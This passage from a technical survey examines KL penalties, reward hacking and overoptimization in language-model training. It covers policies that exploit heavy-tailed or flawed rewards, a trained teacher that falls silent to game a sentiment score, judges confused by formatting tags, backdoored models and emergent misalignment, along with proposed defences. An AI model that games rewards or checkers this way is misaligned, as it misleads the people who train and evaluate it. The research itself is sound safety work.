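| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.0027 |

The last row uses c = 10,000 instead of 10. None of this would work with an exponential tail, because a gain of c would require about c nats no matter how high the threshold was.

The true reward hardly changes in these examples because the policy almost always writes what the reference model would have written. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average also stays close to the reference model's, by the previous section's result for such rewards. The construction also applies to language models. Adding a given token to a text always gives the same new text, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any distribution over texts can be produced by some policy.

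Replacing the budget with a penalty doesn't help. With a heavy-tailed reward, the normalizing constant Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite, so no optimal policy exists and the penalized objective is unbounded above.

It is less clear whether training would find these policies. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other kinds of policy also score well. Under an ordinary penalty, they think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. A policy can then raise its proxy reward by hacking more often, hacking more severely, or giving better answers. In the Pareto example, a policy whose reward exceeds 10,000 once in a thousand answers can raise that threshold to a million at the same frequency. This multiplies the gain by 100 but raises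 the divergence only from 0.0105 to 0.0197 nats. Once hacking supplies most of the reward, the policy loses little by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

Selecting high-scoring texts directly, without any KL term, has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues consider texts that score above a threshold t when the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As t rises, the average true reward of these texts returns to the reference model's average, because a very high score nearly always comes from a huge error. A quantilizer selects texts this way, so under these conditions its gain in true reward disappears as its fraction shrinks, even though its cap on the likelihood ratio still holds.

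No real reward model has heavy tails in the strict sense, because a model with a limited context can receive only finitely many texts, and one of them has the highest score. The theorem still matters in practice if scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. Kwa and colleagues' measurements of two open reward models, described in the next section, mostly suggested light tails. Automatic checkers that return 0 or 1 avoid this failure because their rewards have an upper limit. Heavy tails are more plausible when the reward is a financial return. A developer could clip a trading agent's rewards to a fixed range, but the agent would then have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

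Another option is to replace KL with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. It approaches KL as the order falls to 1, and at infinite order it equals the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, which is the quantity a cap restricts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the average reward finite for sub-Weibull rewards, a heavy-tailed family on which KL budgets fail. The Pareto distribution has a heavier tail than that family, but the idea still works there if the order is high enough. At order 3, the policy with a threshold of 10,000 has a Rényi divergence of about 8 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.01, and the Rényi figure rises with the threshold. In the paper's training tests, higher orders also brought the proxy reward into closer agreement with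 a stand-in for the true reward than KL did. The drawback is presumably the same as for caps, since a Rényi budget also restricts rare excellent texts.

### Light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero. The optimal policy weights each text by exp(reward/β). Because the reward is the sum of the true reward and the error, this weight is the product of a factor for each. The two are independent, so the policy selects for true reward exactly as strongly as it would without the error.

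Suppose that under the reference model the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy averages 2 units of true reward and 8 units of error, at a divergence of 10 nats. Without the error, it would reach the same true reward at a divergence of 2 nats. The error therefore adds 8 nats of divergence but does not lower the true reward.

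Independence is a strong assumption, but it isn't enough to assume instead that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward is again standard normal. Texts with a true reward between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other texts have no error. Among texts with a proxy reward above 5, mediocre texts with large positive errors outnumber texts with a true reward above 5 by nearly 20,000 to one.

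Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward of the selected texts goes to 0 as the threshold rises. For these distributions it actually goes to 1, because a text at the top of the noisy band needs slightly less noise than the others to pass the threshold. Their point still holds, since the true reward stops growing in either case. If the noisy band instead ran from −2 to −1, the limit would be −1, and heavy optimization would leave the policy worse than the reference model.

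This dependence is probably the more relevant danger for current reward models. A reward model is likely to make its largest errors on strange or manipulative texts, which also tend to be bad. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why true reward falls under strong optimization in experiments, even though the reward models they measured appear to have light tails.

### References that imitate trusted people

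The guarantees in the previous section depend on the reference model rarely doing the bad thing. Developers usually trust the model less than the people whose writing it imitates. Training the reference model makes KL(people ‖ reference) small, and the penalty makes KL(policy ‖ reference) small. This doesn't guarantee that the policy is close to the people, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

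Cohen and colleagues show this with a small example. Suppose the people never take a certain action, while the imitator and the policy both take it 0.5% of the time. Then KL(people ‖ imitator) is 0.005 nats and KL(policy ‖ imitator) is zero, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite.

An imitator can easily assign a probability of about 0.5% to an action it has never seen anyone take. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives one in 202 after 200 occasions on which nobody took the action. That estimate is sensible for a predictor, but an optimizer could exploit it, raising the action's probability from 0.5% to 30% on a budget of 1 nat.

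The main theorem generalizes this to an ideal imitator, which predicts using Solomonoff induction. This method considers every computer program that might have generated the data. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The imitator learns from the actions of trusted people, then serves as the reference model for an optimizer with a flawed utility function U. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first time that the agent's next action is likely to send an email to the White House.

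For every program that predicts the people's behavior, there is a switching program that makes the same predictions until E occurs, and from then on predicts actions that pursue U almost optimally. The switching program needs extra code to describe E, U and the level of utility to aim for, plus a fixed amount for the search. If the extra code takes L bits, the switching program's starting weight is 2⁻ᴸ times the original's. The two programs agree about everything before E, so no earlier observation can change that ratio. When E occurs, the imitator therefore still gives a weight of at least 2⁻ᴸ to the idea that the people will now start maximizing U. It follows that the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2⁻ᴸ times the probability that the maximizer would give it, and so

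KL(maximizer ‖ imitator) ≤ L × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × L nats.

This bound covers the entire remaining run, however long. (The formal statement of the theorem has a looser constant, but the proof supports this one.) The bound does not depend on how the people actually behave, so it would be the same even if they would never act like the maximizer. The policy can also copy the imitator without using any of its budget until something unprecedented happens, and then use the whole budget.

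How serious this is depends on L, for which Cohen and colleagues give no figure. Suppose the extra code takes 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of plain text. Switching then raises the KL divergence by up to 693 nats. A limit of 10 nats on a single answer would let the policy switch only about 1.5% of the time, but an agent that writes a million tokens could switch at an average of only 0.0007 nats per token. A cap on the likelihood ratio over the whole run would work much better. If the imitator gives the switch a probability as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a cap of 100 keeps the policy's probability of switching negligible.

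More training data makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but the number of observations does not appear in the bound either. Data helps here only by including more of the simple events, so that whatever is still unprecedented takes more code to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life, which was probably simpler.

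Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. The proof uses events of the form "it is now step T". Some very large numbers, such as 10 to the power of 100, have very short descriptions, so there is always some future step with a short description. However, that step may be extremely far off, and the proposition does not establish when a simple new event will occur. Ordinary experience is better evidence about events within an agent's working life. Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

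The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists, and training might not find it. It assumes that near-maximal utility is dangerous, which depends on U. No real language model performs Solomonoff induction, which cannot be computed exactly. Cohen and colleagues defend it as an idealized model of very careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that a problem there should worry anyone building systems that reason more carefully. The claim most likely to apply to current models is that a good predictor will not rule out simple patterns. In their experiment with a simulated teacher and student (covered in the next section), the policy exploited such a pattern within a modest budget.

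### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to replace the reference model with a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed for a different purpose in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to act.

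Suppose three models of an office worker remain plausible:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Ask a question | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| Delete the files | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 0.2 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weights the three models equally would delete the files 3% of the time, and an optimizer could amplify that. The pessimistic imitator never deletes them, because two of the models give deletion zero probability, but it asks for help one time in five.

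If the set contains the true model of the person, the pessimistic imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the person does. KL divergence divides by this probability, so KL(policy ‖ pessimistic imitator) is at least as large as KL(policy ‖ person). A KL limit against the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit against the person, and actions the person would never take still have probability zero.

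The parameter α sets how unlikely a model must be before it leaves the set. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. This restores the connection between the imitator and the person it imitates, but a KL budget still only loosely limits the probability of rare events.

The drawback is that the imitator continues to need human help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of its probability of asking for help at each step have a finite sum, so that probability can exceed 10% at only finitely many steps. The total number of requests can still grow forever. For example, if the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

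They also tested the imitator in a small simulation of a travel agency whose clients leave if its restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the employee. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

The guarantee is much harder to apply to language models, because it requires the true model to be among the candidates and α to be smaller than that model's prior weight, which nobody knows. Computing the imitator exactly is also infeasible. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. They also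 accept that any method that forbids radically inhuman behavior will limit a system with superhuman abilities.

### Agreement among several models

A related proposal is practical to run today. In consensus sampling, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) describe in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The procedure picks a model at random, draws a text from it, and computes the text's probability under all k models. It accepts the text with probability

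(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it rejects the text, it tries again, and after R failed rounds it returns nothing.

In each round, the chance of producing a given text is exactly the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign it. Over R rounds, the chance of producing a bad text is therefore at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. Suppose two of three models would write a certain bad text once in a million attempts, while a compromised one would write it half the time. Picking a model at random and using its answer would produce the text 17% of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and ten rounds would produce it at most once in 100,000 attempts. The bound holds for every set of bad texts, including sets that nobody has defined.

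When s and R are both 1, consensus sampling gives each text the lowest probability that any model gives it, and with the remaining probability it returns nothing. The pessimistic imitator uses the same rule for single actions instead of whole texts. It needs one of its models to be exactly right, and it learns from every answer it receives, so it makes fewer queries over time. Consensus sampling needs several safe models, but none has to be exactly right. Its models stay fixed, so repeated use does not reduce its refusals. It also provides a likelihood-ratio cap, not just a KL budget.

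The main difficulty is that the method will often refuse to answer unless the safe models frequently give similar probabilities to the same texts. Their overlap is the sum, over all texts, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each text. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of returning nothing after R rounds is at most 0.9 to the power of R. This bound is 35% after ten rounds and falls below 1% only after 44, when the risk multiplier is also 44. The overlap may shrink exponentially with text length, and Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which harmless language models overlapped very little. They expect the method to work better for short or tightly specified answers.

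The image experiment avoided this difficulty. Two of the three sources were the same ordinary image model, and the third used that model to hide a number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. With one round, it returned nothing for 37% of prompts, but with four rounds it returned a picture for every prompt. Thirty trials cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 12%, and the setup was deliberately easy because the third source gave its own pictures a probability of 1.

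Consensus sampling would fail if the models failed together. Kalai and colleagues think it is more useful against backdoors than against adversarial prompts, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor trigger in several models, while an adversarial prompt often works on many models at once. Models trained on similar data may also share the weakness that Cohen and colleagues' theorem describes, though consensus sampling would still limit how far anyone could amplify it. The method would also discard a brilliant answer that only one model could have written. Kalai and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since the one outstanding model might be the malicious one.

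### Wrong answers that earn full reward

A KL penalty cannot supply information that the reward lacks, even when the reference model is trustworthy and rewards are only 0 or 1. Moya and colleagues prove that no adjustment based only on the policy and an automatic checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In both, the checker accepts two kinds of program, A and B, but only A is correct in the first world and only B is correct in the second. Because the checker gives the same verdicts in both worlds, training produces the same record, and any adjustment computed from that record is also the same. To succeed, the adjustment must make the wrong kind of program less likely without making the correct kind less likely. No single adjustment can do this in both worlds, because the kind it must make less likely in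 one is the kind it must not make less likely in the other.

The same comparison shows that no monitor that relies on the training record can reliably detect wrong accepted answers, because it will raise an alarm just as often when every accepted answer is correct as when some are wrong. The 2026 paper *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* illustrates this in practice, using a task where explicit rules determine each decision, so the researchers know both the right decision and the right reason for it. A checker that scored only the decision preferred the unfaithful explanation over the faithful one 50.4% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance.

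The theorem covers a KL penalty, since the penalty's value depends only on the policy and the reference model. Moya and colleagues also show that if exact gradient training starts at the reference model, the divergence never exceeds (1 − initial acceptance rate)/β, and the probability of an accepted error changes by at most the square root of half the divergence. With an initial acceptance rate of 50% and β = 0.1, the divergence could reach 5 nats, which makes the bound on the change useless because it is above 100%. At β = 10, the bound is 16 percentage points. Even then, it limits the size of the change but not its direction. If training has already made the policy more accurate than the reference model, pulling it back toward the reference can make errors more common again.

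The exact KL-penalized optimum keeps the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers the same as in the reference model, but training without a penalty can raise it. Moya and colleagues analyze a toy policy with one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable score. Gradient training increases the relative share of whichever accepted answer is already more common, so the ratio rises if the error starts out more common than the correct answer.

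A similar decline occurred in Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The impossibility result covers only guarantees that hold whichever accepted answers turn out to be wrong, so a penalty may still help on a particular task. A developer who knows that programs with memorized test answers are always wrong has ruled out one of the two worlds. A reference model trained on human text may also carry some information about correctness, since people have reasons to publish code that works. The theorem means that any success must come from knowledge of this kind, which more verdicts from the same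 checker cannot replace.

### What audits add

Moya and colleagues get the missing information by auditing accepted answers. They use the audited errors to compute the direction in which training would make those errors more likely, then push the policy the opposite way. They first remove any part of the push that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate grows. Accepted answers are either correct or errors, so any probability the push takes from errors must go to correct answers.

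The guarantee requires the audits to cover every accepted error that the policy actually produces, and the push to outweigh the pressure from the checker. It also assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a checker that never rejects a correct answer. Real training satisfies none of these exactly, but correctness in the digit task still reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. That task has a single obvious kind of error, which a partial audit will find quickly.

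Auditing the reference model's own answers is a poor way to find a judge's rare errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a toy case with one good answer and K bad ones that a flawed judge overrates. The reference model rarely writes a bad answer, so random audits make the judge look accurate, and KL-penalized training then concentrates the model's output on the bad answers that the audits missed.

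Suppose 100 bad answers have a combined probability of one in a thousand. The paper's theorem implies that even after 71,000 audits of the reference model's answers, the trained model would, with 95% probability, write bad answers more than 10% of the time. About 1,500 audits would be enough to prevent this, with the same confidence, if the developer drew the answers from the paper's "envelope distribution". The developer can approximate this distribution by training a model against the flawed judge, then sampling from that model in a way that favors its less likely answers.

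In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with samples from the reference model left the reward hacking in place, while envelope samples reduced it. The method assumes that the judge's scores are never too far from the true reward, which developers usually cannot check. It also requires them to train a model that exploits the judge before they can find the judge's errors.

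## Training experiments with KL penalties

The proofs describe the best or worst policy that a penalty or budget permits. Training usually stops short of the optimum, so only experiments can show how much protection developers get in practice. The true reward is hard to measure, since a developer who could score it reliably would train on it directly. Researchers therefore use a strong scorer to stand in for the true reward, train against a weaker one, and record both scores.

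### Overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. They optimized a small GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling. These models are now outdated, but the general pattern of the results has held up.

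The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at a/b, so a policy with four times the KL divergence of the best policy has lost all the improvement. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

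Gao and colleagues did most of their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty. In a separate set of runs, they varied the penalty's weight and found that a heavier penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. At any given divergence, though, the gold score was the same as in a run without a penalty, so stopping the unpenalized run early would have worked just as well. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

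They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent versions, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting any reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially while adding little divergence.

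*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B that gave scores without reasoning first, and used a much larger model as the gold judge. Policies trained with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all showed similar reward hacking.

### Learning from preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy gives

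r(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z.

For two answers to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel when we subtract one reward from the other. A developer can therefore train the policy directly on pairs of answers, so that the answer people preferred has the higher implied reward. The KL penalty remains implicitly, through β.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well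 as the formula. With loose KL constraints, quality peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

The two studies found different effects of policy size. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence. In the later experiment, the smallest model drifted much further from the reference model than the larger ones did under the same settings, and it got worse almost immediately.

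Rafailov and colleagues also found that an answer's length alone better predicted the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy when the model was smaller or the KL budget was tighter. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to diverge from the reference model, relies on the simplest features available. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but did not stop the overoptimization.

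### A teacher that learns to say nothing

A 2024 experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how a policy can use a limited KL budget to adopt a simple behavior. The policy being trained wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without assistant training, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference model. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

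An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Once the teacher found a strategy that earned enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to restrain it kept the teacher from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, which is stricter than normal industry practice.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent, and the student replied with silence too. The classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, and because silent turns use few tokens, many fit into one conversation and their rewards add up. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or reliably make the student silent, but it still used almost all of that budget to move toward silence.

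Most of the teacher's KL divergence from the reference model came in the first few turns. After several silent exchanges, the reference model itself assigns a high probability to more silence, so continuing adds almost no divergence. The policy in the proof of Cohen and colleagues' theorem also incurs most of its divergence when it switches. Lengthening the conversation without raising the total KL budget left silence about as frequent with 10 nats and made it more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token had fallen.

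GPT-3.5-turbo then judged pairs of conversations. It rated the reference model's teaching above the 10-nat policy's in 84.7% of pairs and above the 20-nat policy's in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat policy above the 20-nat policy in 82.3% of pairs. The margins of error were about four percentage points.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the policy had probably moved further from real teachers than from the reference model. A KL divergence of ten nats allows a policy to always do something the reference model would do once in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said, "I didn't want to bother you." Their guess is plausible, but they did not measure it.

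The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy earned much less reward than the others, so the reported figures describe only the policies that optimized successfully. The experiment also doesn't test the theory's claim that near-optimal policies are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than earning a high reward. It does show that a moderate KL budget can be enough for a lasting change in behavior if the reference model tends to continue whatever pattern the policy starts.

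### Measuring the tails of reward models

Catastrophic Goodhart requires a heavy-tailed reward, so Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normally distributed, so their tails appear to be light. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, but a usable reference model would not write anything like those strings.

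Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring strings with a faster version of a method that attackers use against chatbots. The best string they found scored 2.2377 and had a log-probability of about −1,339.7 under Llama. They considered a policy that writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama. Its KL divergence is approximately

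0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats.

The paper's printed formula has a minus sign before 1,339.7, but the result is correct. Its formula for the gain in average reward subtracts a base reward of 0.3329 from 2.2377, which would make the gain 0.019, but the paper reports 0.02571. That would be right if Llama's average reward were −0.3329, so the paper may have dropped a minus sign.

Either gain is tiny for a divergence of 13.35 nats. If rewards are normally distributed, a policy with the same divergence could write only the best 1.6 in every million of the reference model's texts, which would raise its average reward by nearly five standard deviations. The discovered string is far too improbable to be worth using. With a divergence limit of 0.1 nats, a string this unlikely would have to score about 13,000 to raise the average reward by one unit.

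These measurements make the theorem less of a concern for ordinary reward models, but they cover only two models, both now old. The search could examine only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and a heavy-tailed error is unlikely but still possible when the total score is light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues also trained Pythia 1B on a reward with an added heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". The software adjusted the penalty to aim for a fixed KL divergence. The model at first wrote reasonable text that slightly overused "the", but eventually filled its answers with the word and earned proxy rewards above a billion. This shows that a heavy-tailed reward can defeat a KL penalty in real training, although the researchers built the flaw in deliberately and note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

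### Penalizing rare texts and unfamiliar situations

Another option is to change how the penalty measures distance. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's own behavior. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. They replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

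χ² = average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1, over texts y that the policy writes.

If r is the correlation between the two rewards, they prove that

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. When the bracket is positive, the true reward must have improved.

In the earlier example of three medical answers, r is 0.57. At β = 2, χ² is 0.30 and the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.038; it rises by 0.043. At β = 0.5, χ² is 82 and the theorem allows the true reward to fall by up to 1.34; it falls by 1.13.

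To use this guarantee, a developer needs a good estimate of r, which can be hard to get. The reference model writes C, the answer that the proxy overrates, in one of every hundred samples on average. A developer who checked 100 samples would have a 37% chance of never seeing it. Without C, the other two answers give a perfect correlation, so the developer would wrongly conclude that no penalty was necessary.

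The chi-squared divergence averages the likelihood ratio, while KL averages its logarithm, so chi-squared is much more sensitive to texts that are rare under the reference model. Laidlaw and colleagues' objective penalizes the square root of chi-squared, which is about 10 for a policy that always writes C. If C were a hundred times rarer, the square root would be about 100, while the KL divergence would only double. A chi-squared budget also limits rare events much more tightly. With a budget of 1, an event that the reference model produces once in a million answers can happen at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a KL budget of 1 nat.

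They also propose comparing the situations that policies reach, not just their actions. An occupancy measure records how often an agent is in each situation and what it does there. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the shortfall accumulated and pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy depends directly on those glucose levels.

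Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
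| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

All the penalties prevented the collapse that happened without one. In the pandemic and glucose settings, penalties on actions achieved almost nothing beyond that, but penalties on occupancy brought real improvements. The evidence that occupancy penalties work better is much weaker for language models. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalizing occupancy is equivalent to penalizing actions, and the difference between chi-squared and KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Occupancy may matter more for agents that use tools over many steps, but none of these settings involved such an agent.

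Each result in the table also uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a developer who could measure only the proxy reward could not identify. Occupancy penalties are harder to run because they require training a second network to estimate the divergence.

### Flat rewards and moving references

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to keep the policy where the proxy reward is accurate, without requiring it to stay near its starting point. They argue that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks in the proxy, where a trivial change such as an extra bracket raises the score sharply. If the true reward varies smoothly with an answer's meaning, such peaks must be errors. Their method favors flatter regions by penalizing the squared size of the gradient, which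 measures how steeply the expected reward changes with the policy's weights.

They first observed the effect with a simpler technique called reference resets, which periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. In theory, this should do nothing that a weaker penalty can't. The first optimum multiplies each original probability by exp(r/β). Using that optimum as the next reference multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so after i rounds the total factor is exp(i·r/β). A penalty weight of β/i with the original reference gives the same optimum.

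No single penalty weight worked as well as resetting the reference model. On a summarization task judged by a gold reward model, Pythia 1B's summaries beat the dataset's in 62.2% of comparisons when it was trained with a fixed reference and 78.1% when it was trained with resets. Resets also helped two of the three other models tested, but made almost no difference for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

Since the optima are the same, at least one of the methods must have stopped short of its optimum. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage to continuing training after the reward levels off in each round. The gradient then shrinks, and the reward model becomes more accurate on the answers the policy now writes, so the next round starts where the proxy is more trustworthy. Resets also require many more training steps, which may account for some of the improvement.

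Penalizing the gradient directly did better than a KL penalty in all the comparisons below, which use models from the Qwen 2.5 family. Instruction-following results are win rates against reference answers, and math results are test accuracy.

| Task | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, trained reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
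| Instructions, trained reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, trained reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Math, automatic checker | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Math, automatic checker | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Math, language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Math, language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty's largest benefit came with the 1.5B model and a language-model judge. Without a penalty, accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. In this kind of run, models learned to confuse the judge with brackets and invented formatting tags. Most of the KL penalty's benefit here could come from stopping the policy before it collapsed, which would fit Gao and colleagues' result. The instruction-following runs are harder to reconcile with that result, because the researchers stopped them early based on their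 win rate during training, and the KL penalty still improved the results at all three model sizes. Gao and colleagues' finding may therefore not hold for every training setup.

With an automatic checker, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by eight percentage points. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines cases where an automatic checker accepts both correct answers and hacks. In one case, training without a penalty made hacks less common than in the reference model. Raising β to 0.3 removed this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. As the formula for the optimum implies, the penalty preserves the reference model's mix of accepted answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty.

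The theoretical argument for gradient regularization assumes continuous actions, which text does not have, and the largest model in the table has only 3 billion parameters. The method could also steer the policy into a broad, flat region where the proxy is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen, but they recommend watching for it in new settings.

### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

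Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on new examples, can have broad effects even when the examples are narrow. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. To try to prevent this, a company that sells access to fine-tuning could add a KL penalty to every customer's training run, with its own safety-trained model as the reference.

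Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, and measured the divergence on these training examples, not on text the model had written. A language model judged the trained model's answers to general questions and to questions from the training topic. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

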